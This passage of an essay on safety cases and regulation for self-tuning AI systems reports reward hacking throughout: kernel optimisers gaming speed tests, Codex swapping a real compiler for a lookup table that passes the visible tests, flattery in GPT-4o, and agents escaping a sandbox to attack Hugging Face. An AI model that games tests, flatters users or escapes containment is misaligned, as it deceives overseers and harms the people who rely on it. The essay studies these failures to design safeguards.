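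This leaves a manufacturer without a described way to show that such a system is safe, though it is not a ban. The manufacturer can still collect data in service, retrain the model on the ground and seek approval for the new version. Engineers can then test the same version that is approved and flown, but the system adapts more slowly.

### An alarm that moves its own threshold

Suppose a hospital alarm calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 for each patient and sounds when the score passes a threshold, initially 70. The threshold rises slightly whenever a nurse marks an alarm as false and falls slightly whenever a nurse confirms one. It is a behaviour parameter, like the autopilot's gain. Before sale, the maker tests several thresholds on records from many hospitals:

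| Threshold | Real emergencies caught | Patient-days without a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 90% | 94% |
| 75 | 88.5% | 95% |
| 80 | 85% | 98% |

The maker's plan allows sensitivity to fall by at most two percentage points. A threshold of 75 meets this limit and 80 doesn't, so the maker declares a range from 65 to 75.

The test needs enough emergencies to show that the loss stays within two points. With records of 200 emergencies, going from 70 to 75 would miss three more of them, a loss of 1.5 points, but a 95% confidence interval for that loss reaches about 4.3 points. With 4,000 emergencies and 60 extra misses, the same loss, the interval reaches only about 1.9. A ward with ten emergencies a week would need nearly eight years to collect that many, so the alarm can't use its own ward's data to check each weekly adjustment.

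The alarm's threshold is a single number in a narrow range, so the maker can test all eleven whole-number settings before sale. Under the FDA's approach, the alarm could then switch between them without a new application, provided the authorised plan covers automatic local changes and the maker follows the protocol. Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act would allow the same in Europe if the alarm counts as high-risk and the maker has documented the range. EASA's concept paper has no equivalent for a model in an aircraft.

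A declared range limits the damage from a bad signal but doesn't correct the signal. The alarm's output affects the data used to tune it. When the alarm misses an emergency, it makes no sound, so nurses have nothing to mark as right or wrong, and the miss never lowers the threshold. Tired staff may also dismiss real alarms, which raises the threshold.

Article 15(4) would require the maker to deal with this loop if the missing data biased the alarm's later outputs. Hospital staff could search patient records for emergencies that set off no alarm and add them to the data used to adjust it. The FDA's guidance leads to a similar precaution because the maker has to justify its reference standard and its plan for monitoring performance. A panel of doctors reviewing records is a better standard than nurses' button presses, which cover only the alarms that sounded.

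Neither set of rules specifies how many missed emergencies to accept in exchange for fewer alarms on the ward at night. The maker proposes the two-point margin, and the FDA or whoever carries out the European assessment must judge whether it is acceptable.

### An alarm that reweights its own score

Now suppose the alarm also tunes the score by which it judges its own performance:

P = w₁ × (emergencies caught) + w₂ × (patient-days without a false alarm).

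Both weights start at 0.5, and the alarm may move each between 0.3 and 0.7 as long as they add up to 1. At a threshold of 70, P is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.94 = 0.920. At 80, P is 0.915, so the alarm ranks 70 higher.

If the alarm adjusts the weights to raise P, it moves weight to the component that is already higher, as the two-weight chatbot did. At w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.7, a threshold of 70 scores 0.928 and a threshold of 80 scores 0.941. The alarm therefore switches to 80, where it misses 15% of emergencies instead of 10%. Its score rises from 0.920 to 0.941, although the new threshold scores lower than the old one under the original weights.

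A change plan might allow this, depending on how the maker uses P. If P only guides the tuning, the maker could declare the change in weights and explain why it was made. The FDA includes loss functions and optimisation criteria among the parts of a device that a company may plan to modify. The new version would still have to pass the fixed sensitivity test, and a version with a threshold of 80 would fail.

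If the protocol uses P as its pass mark, changing P's weighting changes the protocol. The FDA generally expects a change to an authorised plan to need a new application, so the alarm couldn't make that change on its own. A single weighted score can also hide a loss in one measure when another, such as sensitivity, improves. The FDA suggests that companies consider how they will test that such a gain doesn't cause an unacceptable loss elsewhere.

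A maker might try to avoid this by declaring the range of weights in the original plan. The guidance doesn't settle whether a pass mark with movable weights counts as predefined, since the formula is fixed in advance but the alarm sets the weights after calculating which ones raise its score. A stricter plan would require each new version to pass under every permitted weighting. Since P is a weighted sum, testing the two extremes is enough. The threshold of 80 would fail at w₁ = 0.7, where it scores 0.889 and the threshold of 70 scores 0.912.

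The AI Act leaves more room for a system to change its measure of success. The test in Article 43(4) is whether the provider determined and documented a change in advance, and it applies to this change as it does to any other. Article 15(4) may not restrict the change either, because the alarm can reweight P without its outputs affecting its later inputs. Article 15(3) requires the instructions to state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. This would make a changed measure easier to notice, but it doesn't determine who may change it.

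The American guidance is fairly clear when the measure serves as a test. The maker may propose a new one, and the FDA reviews it. When the measure only guides learning, both systems let the maker decide in advance how much freedom the product gets, subject to the other requirements. Hospitals and patients can read the labelling but otherwise have little say, although the FDA suggests that makers consider letting users opt out of an update.

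### Delay and foresight

Applying for approval takes time, and makers complain that this keeps patients waiting for improvements. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, warned in its letter *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (October 2026) that a framework poorly calibrated "in either direction" could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment. Delay can also harm safety, because a hospital's patients and equipment change and, as Behdin and colleagues argue, a fixed system gets worse when the world around it changes.

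The change plan is the FDA's main response to this complaint, since it moves the review to before the first sale so the company can avoid later ones. In *Final Guidance* (2025), an FDA webinar for manufacturers, officials stressed that a plan is optional and that companies can still apply separately for each change. Companies that commented on the draft had asked the FDA to allow more types of change, and the officials said the final version added some. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), a review by an adviser on device regulation, found that the allowed types had changed little.

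The dispute is about more than the length of the list. A plan speeds up only the changes that the manufacturer foresaw and knew how to test, whereas supporters of continual learning want systems that can adapt to what nobody foresaw. The FDA says it must be able to judge in advance whether the changed device will remain safe and effective. It can't do this from a plan if, for example, the change gives the device a new intended use.

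Generative AI makes such foresight harder, because a device may accept almost any question and its behaviour can change with its instructions or the general-purpose model underneath. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on these devices. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the discussion paper changes no policy.

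That exchange would give makers more of the speed they want, but its safety would depend on the monitoring. A ward that counted only false alarms would see the self-weighting alarm improve, even as it missed more emergencies. To detect those misses, someone would have to look for patients who became unstable while the alarm stayed silent.

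## The safety case for limiting self-tuning

A regulator who approves a product that keeps learning has to trust versions of it that don't exist yet. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers support this kind of trust with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most capable AI models should be able to make a safety case both before training a model and before releasing it.

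A safety case consists of a claim, an argument for the claim, and evidence for each step of the argument. For a self-tuning system, the claim might be that in its stated use the system stays within behaviour its makers have tested. The argument could run as follows:

1. The system can reach only certain settings and behaviours.
2. Its makers have tested all of these, or enough of them to speak for the rest.
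3. The tests measure what the makers actually want.
4. If the system leaves the tested range anyway, a monitor notices and restores a tested version in time.

The hospital alarm's makers can show that it can use only eleven thresholds and that they tested every one. The weak point in their safety case is that the test records may not resemble the patients on a given ward. Nobody can list every setting that a language model could reach by retraining on live use, so its makers depend much more on limits that slow, check or reverse its changes.

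### An outer objective that the update cannot reach

Let F be the outer objective, and let c stand for everything F draws on apart from η and θ, such as a critic's estimates or the data that users supply. When the system changes η slightly, the score changes at the rate

dF/dη = ∂F/∂η + (∂F/∂θ)(dθ/dη) + (∂F/∂c)(dc/dη).

The term ∂F/∂η is the gain from rewriting the formula, the term with θ is the gain from behaving differently, and the term with c is the gain from changing the formula's inputs.

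If the update can't change the scoring formula F, ∂F/∂η is zero. This limit would have stopped the two-weight chatbot and the alarm that reweighted its own score. It does little to hold back performance, since STACX tuned eighteen settings under a fixed outer loss and still scored far higher than the program it extended.

The term with c remains, and the self-tuned discount factor failed there because the critic still depended on γ until Bonnet and colleagues added a second critic. The simulated news recommender also gained through c, by changing its readers. The makers therefore need a list of every input to the formula and what could change each one, as well as a proof that the system can't edit the formula.

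The term with θ can also mislead. Composer broke its tool calls under a reward it had no power to edit.

### Bounds on each parameter

Projection, which kept the autopilot's gain within a fixed range, works equally well for a reward weight or a discount factor. An upper limit would have stopped the runaway gain in Rohrs's example, but it did not save the X-15, because the limit was set too high for dense air.

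Bounds on the weights also don't correct a wrong proxy. Suppose the chatbot's designers let each weight move only between 0.4 and 0.6. With a weight of 0.6 on engagement and 0.4 on accuracy, the change of style that lowers accuracy by 0.10 and raises engagement by 0.09 adds 0.6 × 0.09 − 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.014 to the reward, so training encourages it. A minimum weight of 0.48 on accuracy would discourage that change, but not one that raises engagement by 0.12 for the same loss of accuracy. If flattery raised engagement by 0.20 for that loss, it would increase the reward at every setting in the original range.

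Testing the whole permitted range soon becomes impossible as the number of settings grows. Five values for each of STACX's eighteen settings give about 3.8 trillion combinations. Testing only the two ends of each range takes 262,144 runs, and is enough only when the result varies in a straight line between them, as the alarm's weighted score did.

Bounds on the control parameters η do little to constrain the learned parameters θ. A network can learn very different behaviour while every control parameter stays at the value the engineers set.

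### A cap on total movement

A cap limits how far the system may move in total, in any direction. Halving each of the chatbot's steps likewise limited how far its weights moved.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, give a more general reason to cap movement. They add up the sizes of all the training steps and call the sum the step-mass, M. Their theorem concerns the generalisation gap, which is the average loss on new examples minus the average loss on the training examples. The expected gap is at most

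(2LG/m) × M × e^(βM),

where m is the number of training examples, L and G are upper limits on how fast the loss can change with θ, and β is an upper limit on how fast its slope can change.

The proof replaces one training example with another. The program picks that example on about one step in m, and each such step can move θ only a limited distance from where it would otherwise have been. Later steps may widen the difference, which produces the exponential. If the replacement hardly changes the final θ, the program can't have relied much on any single example, so it should do about as well on new examples as on the ones it trained on.

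With L = G = β = 1 and 10,000 training examples, the gap is at most 0.0005 when M = 1, 0.15 when M = 5, and 1.5 when M = 7. The last limit is useless for a loss that never exceeds 1, so the cap has to be tight to guarantee anything.

The theorem also does not apply to many self-tuning systems. It requires that replacing one training example leaves the sequence of step sizes unchanged. A learner that sets its step sizes from its own training results breaks this condition, though its designers could choose them from separate data. The theorem further assumes that the learner samples from a fixed set of examples, whereas a reinforcement learner generates its data as it learns.

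Even where the theorem applies, it compares the same loss on old and new examples. The gap between those losses is zero for a chatbot that flatters its users as much after training as during it.

#### The curve of true reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when the reward itself is wrong. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones on its ratings. They could then optimise against a small model and measure the "true" reward with the large one.

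They measured distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. When a program picked the best of several answers by the small model's score, the true reward closely followed

d(α − βd),

where α sets the early gain and β sets how fast errors in the small model eat into it. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for instance, the true reward peaks at d = 2 and is back at its starting level by d = 4, while the small model's score keeps rising. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with the logarithm of d in place of the last d.

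The curve suggests stopping at the peak, but later work has made that rule harder to apply. Moskovitz and colleagues found that the peak moves when a system optimises two correlated rewards together. KL divergence may also be the wrong measure of distance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) cites work by Laidlaw and others showing that it often helps to compare the situations two policies reach instead of the actions they choose. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, any penalty on distance that ruled out the hack would also rule out the improvement.

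#### Ten steps and a hundred

Language models that rewrite code show the same divergence over a long search. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes an earlier study in which models tried to speed up 43 kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. The models saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself, but the researchers also measured the speed of a full training job that used the kernel. They counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel ran faster by itself but the training job failed or got no faster.

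Reward hacking rose from 26.4% to 57.8% as optimisation steps increased from 10 to 100. Elsewhere the study describes these figures as the gap between the share of tasks that improved on the visible measure and the share that really improved. That description fits better with the overall hacking rate of 73.8%, because a kernel that speeds up only the full job narrows the gap without lowering the hacking rate.

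The count includes both exploits, such as switching off the calculation of gradients, and legitimate speed-ups that made no difference to the larger job. The study is good evidence that long searches find changes that improve a narrow measure without improving the larger job, but weaker evidence about how often models exploit such a measure on purpose.

A cap of ten steps would have kept the gap at its lower value, and the researchers think the early steps found most of the real gains. But a cap on the number or size of steps doesn't limit how much a single step can change what the program does. For example, one edit can switch off the gradients.

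### An independent evaluator

An evaluator is independent if the system doesn't train on the evaluator's judgments or influence how the evaluator makes them. External scores would have exposed the model that inflated its own grades, and a small set of problems with known answers did show when to stop majority-vote training.

SpecBench contains 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The coding agent sees tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests combine the features, as real use would, but add no requirements beyond the specification.

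On one task, OpenAI's agent Codex had to write a C compiler. It wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose the table because it had the higher visible score, although an evaluator with access to the hidden tests would have chosen the compiler.

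Such blatant exploits were rare. More often, the agents wrote features that worked separately but not together. The gap between visible and hidden scores grew with program size. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Giving the agent more of the evaluator's tests makes them part of the proxy it optimises, and this remedy had mixed results. On a database task, adding tests that combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9, but on the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points.

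An independent evaluator can also miss the same faults as the makers. Zhao and colleagues examined a different C compiler, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision. The compiler passed a standard suite of over 900 programs but only 83.3% of SpecBench's hidden tests, mainly because it accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject. The standard suite contained only valid programs, so an independent evaluator using the same suite would have missed the fault too.

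#### Self-criticism and outside supervision

A model's review of its own work is a poor substitute for an outside check. In the kernel study, the researchers sometimes asked the model to review its own search for signs of reward hacking. Reviews after every new record score cut the hacking rate from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a second benchmark, which covered algorithms for problems such as scheduling and packing, the same reviews raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

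In *ANCHOR*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a separate language model to supervise two systems in which a model sets itself problems, solves them and trains on the results. The supervisor reviews the problems, the reasoning, the answers and the results of running the code. It is allowed to point out errors and risks but not to supply solutions. The system then adds a summary of the reviews to the model's instructions for later rounds.

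The largest gain in resistance to reward hacking came with the model Qwen3-8B:

| Version | Harmful requests that succeeded | Reward hacking resisted | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 19.2% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| After self-training | 12.8% | 34.1% | 65.5% |
| With fixed safety instructions | 11.2% | 43.9% | 65.3% |
| With the supervisor | 7.9% | 73.2% | 64.6% |

The fixed instructions contained the same general rules but no reviews, so most of the improvement seems to come from the feedback. The supervisor helped other models less. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's resistance from 36.6% to 46.3%, still below the 56.1% the model had before self-training, and made no difference on the smallest model. All the resistance scores are multiples of 1/41, which suggests the test had only 41 cases.

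Most of the gain came when the supervisor reviewed 30% to 40% of the material, and more frequent review added little. With review at every step, a training step on Qwen3-8B took 19.3 minutes instead of 17.4. Reviews of the results of running the code were the most useful, which suggests that the supervisor works best with facts it didn't have to judge for itself.

The supervisor can't reject an update or change the reward. It makes drift less likely but doesn't limit how much drift can occur, so its results belong in a safety case only as supporting evidence.

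### A release test with rollback

A release test compares each candidate version with fixed pass marks, and rollback restores an earlier version if a bad one gets through. Together they would stop many failures that the other limits miss, including faults with no known cause. They can't stop a fault that nobody tests for. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o, so the flattering version passed.

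A test that looks strict for yearly releases can also be quite weak for frequent ones. A company that releases a version every five hours runs the test 144 times in a 30-day month. If every candidate were worse than the version in use and 5% of them passed, about seven bad versions would ship each month. If only one candidate in ten were worse, about 0.7 would ship each month, or eight or nine a year.

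Wang and colleagues propose a rule whose guarantee doesn't weaken with the number of releases. It has two conditions, or gates:

- On a separate set of validation examples, the candidate must beat the current version by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the largest sampling error to expect for any permitted model, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth having.
- The candidate must belong to a family of models, fixed in advance, with limited capacity. Capacity here means the largest number of examples that the family could label in every possible way.

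The margin includes 2ε because the candidate may look better than it is by ε, and the current version worse by ε. Even then, an observed lead of 2ε + τ leaves a real improvement of τ. Because ε covers the whole family at once, the makers can use the same examples to test any number of candidates, as long as they don't change the family or the margin in response to the results.

The capacity gate stops a learner from growing so large that it fits the validation examples by chance, but it also makes the rule impractical for large networks. Ignoring constants, ε is about the square root of the ratio of capacity to the number of examples. For a capacity of 100, a million examples give an ε of 0.01. For a capacity of 8 billion, roughly one for each parameter of a small language model, the same ε would take 80 trillion examples.

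The guarantee also assumes that the examples come from a fixed distribution and that the system can't weaken the gates. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that any program guarding the gates needs protection too, a regress they don't claim to have solved. They list three possible protections: making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or requiring every change to a gate to pass a gate of its own.

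#### Old scores that keep bad versions

Rollback depends on knowing which earlier versions are safe now. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, show how relying on a record of past test results can misidentify those versions. They had language models repeatedly edit programs that check permissions before acting. Every run began with a correct program, and the models tried to reduce the resources it used.

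One program saved money by storing a permission and checking it again only when the local access token changed. It passed every test. The researchers then changed the service so that someone higher up could withdraw a permission without changing the token, and the program kept acting after it had lost permission.

New tests exposed the fault, but the archive still held the old scores, so the faulty program still ranked first. In 22 of 48 runs, selection by old scores kept an unsafe program in use to the end, even though the archive already held a correct one. When the researchers rescored the stored programs, selection chose a correct program in all 48 runs. Five of the 48 still failed on tests that combined events in new ways, three of them by acting without permission, so rescoring helped only with faults that the scoring tests covered.

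A second problem arises when no proposed replacement passes, because most systems then keep the current program even if it has failed too. Zhang and colleagues found 14 cases in which the current program and both proposed replacements failed. All 14 remained unsafe when the current program was kept, but became safe when the system returned to the original.

The original is a good fallback only while it still passes. In another test, a rule change made every stored program wrong, and the only safe response was to pause until an editor produced one that passed. A rollback plan therefore needs a check of the old version under current conditions and a decision about what to do if it fails.

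The starting point for a repair also matters. For the same 42 faulty programs, six rounds of editing the faulty code left 14 unsafe, while six rounds of editing the original code left one. Faults evidently persist when the editor keeps revising the program that contains them.

These were small, controlled tasks with a correct starting program and reliable tests, and few products have either. But the selection errors came from ordinary design choices, and a company that keeps old versions and their scores could easily make the same errors.

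### Human approval of reward changes

At Cursor, only staff change the reward. This limit would have stopped the two-weight chatbot's first step if the reviewer had noticed that the answers hadn't improved. It would also have kept the gridworld agent from flipping the switches that set its reward.

Requiring human approval for changes to the reward does nothing about exploits of the existing reward until someone notices them. People also approve bad changes. OpenAI's staff chose to add users' ratings to GPT-4o's reward, and they could not easily have predicted the result from the formula. A reviewer has to predict what a system will learn under a new reward, which is hard even for specialists.

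Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ask people to judge behaviour instead. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, starts with a reward function that a person has written and with a reference policy, which can be a simple set of rules or an older system. It then repeats four steps:

1. The program trains a policy on the current reward function.
2. It pairs examples of that policy's behaviour with examples from the reference policy.
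3. People say which example in each pair they prefer.
4. The program learns a correction and adds it to the original reward function.

One test concerns self-driving cars on a motorway. The written reward is the average speed of traffic, and the cars learn to raise it by blocking the slip road so that nobody can join. If this behaviour earns 10 and ordinary driving earns 8, but people prefer ordinary driving, the method could correct the order by raising the 8 or lowering the 10. It favours lowering the 10, on the assumption that reward hacking usually comes from rewards that are too generous. It is also designed to leave the reward unchanged wherever it already matches people's choices.

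Across four tasks (traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and a tomato garden), the method matched or beat every alternative tested, usually with fewer comparisons. It also beat the reference policy on all four tasks, and it did better than keeping the policy close to the reference, an approach that works badly when the reference is poor.

A program, rather than people, generated the preferences in these tests from the true reward with some random noise, so they contained none of the consistent mistakes that people make. On the insulin task, results got worse when the researchers trained on the repaired reward for longer than they had during the repair. The repaired reward was therefore still a proxy that a system could over-optimize.

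The people whose preferences a real system collects would also see only part of what it does. The travellers who couldn't see that their booking had failed would have preferred the model that claimed success. If the system can influence those people, its reward-learning process becomes riggable again.

### The price in lost adaptation

Every limit blocks some good changes along with the bad ones. If ε and τ are both one percentage point, the two-gate rule requires an observed lead of three points. A system that could improve by one real point with each release would probably never release anything, even though five such releases would be worth having. Similarly, once a system reaches a cap on total movement, it can't respond to new conditions until people raise the cap.

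Zhang and colleagues measured part of this loss. The original programs were fully correct. With full testing from the start, or with rollback to versions that passed current tests, the final programs were also fully correct and cost over 43% less to run than the originals. So in these tasks, the limits preserved much of the benefit of adaptation. However, the saving excludes the cost of testing, and a program that runs only briefly may never save enough to cover it.

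The same experiments complicate the argument that a fixed system gets worse as the world changes. When permissions began to depend on someone further up, the unmodified programs stayed correct because they checked every request. The optimised programs failed because they had saved money by relying on a fact that was no longer true. But a fixed program has no advantage when a change in the rules makes it wrong too. Pausing it is then safe as far as permissions are concerned, but users get no work done until someone repairs it.

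Some limits are also more burdensome than others. Fixing the outer objective only stops a system from redefining success, which users rarely want it to do. Requiring human approval for reward changes adds little work if such changes are rare. A tight cap or a very strict release test hinders a system most when conditions change quickly, which is when continual learning is supposed to help.

### OpenAI's proposal for training

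In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed applying this kind of argument to training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

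Several of its guidelines correspond to the limits above. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should clean their training data and avoid rewarding a model for reward hacking. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide it. A monitoring system should alert a person and automatically pause a run before misbehaviour leads to harm. Developers should also keep records that nobody can alter, to help them investigate what went wrong.

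The proposal also relies on containment. A sandbox is meant to keep untested behaviour from reaching anything important. During training, when developers expect the model to try things they haven't seen, that claim may be easier to defend than the claim that the model will stay within tested behaviour. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, concludes from this incident that sandboxing alone is not enough.

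By then the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. It acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases. It had already held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did poorly on tests of honesty and of staying within its instructions.

These are a company's descriptions of its own safeguards, and outsiders can't yet check how well it applies them. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that the September guidelines would be enough but thought adopting them fully would be far better than current practice.

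The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, and OpenAI's later account also separates research from public release, with a review between them. Cursor's five-hour cycle doesn't fit this division, because customers use each version of Composer before the next round of training begins. A safety case for that cycle would have to cover the training and the product together, and would need updating as both changed.
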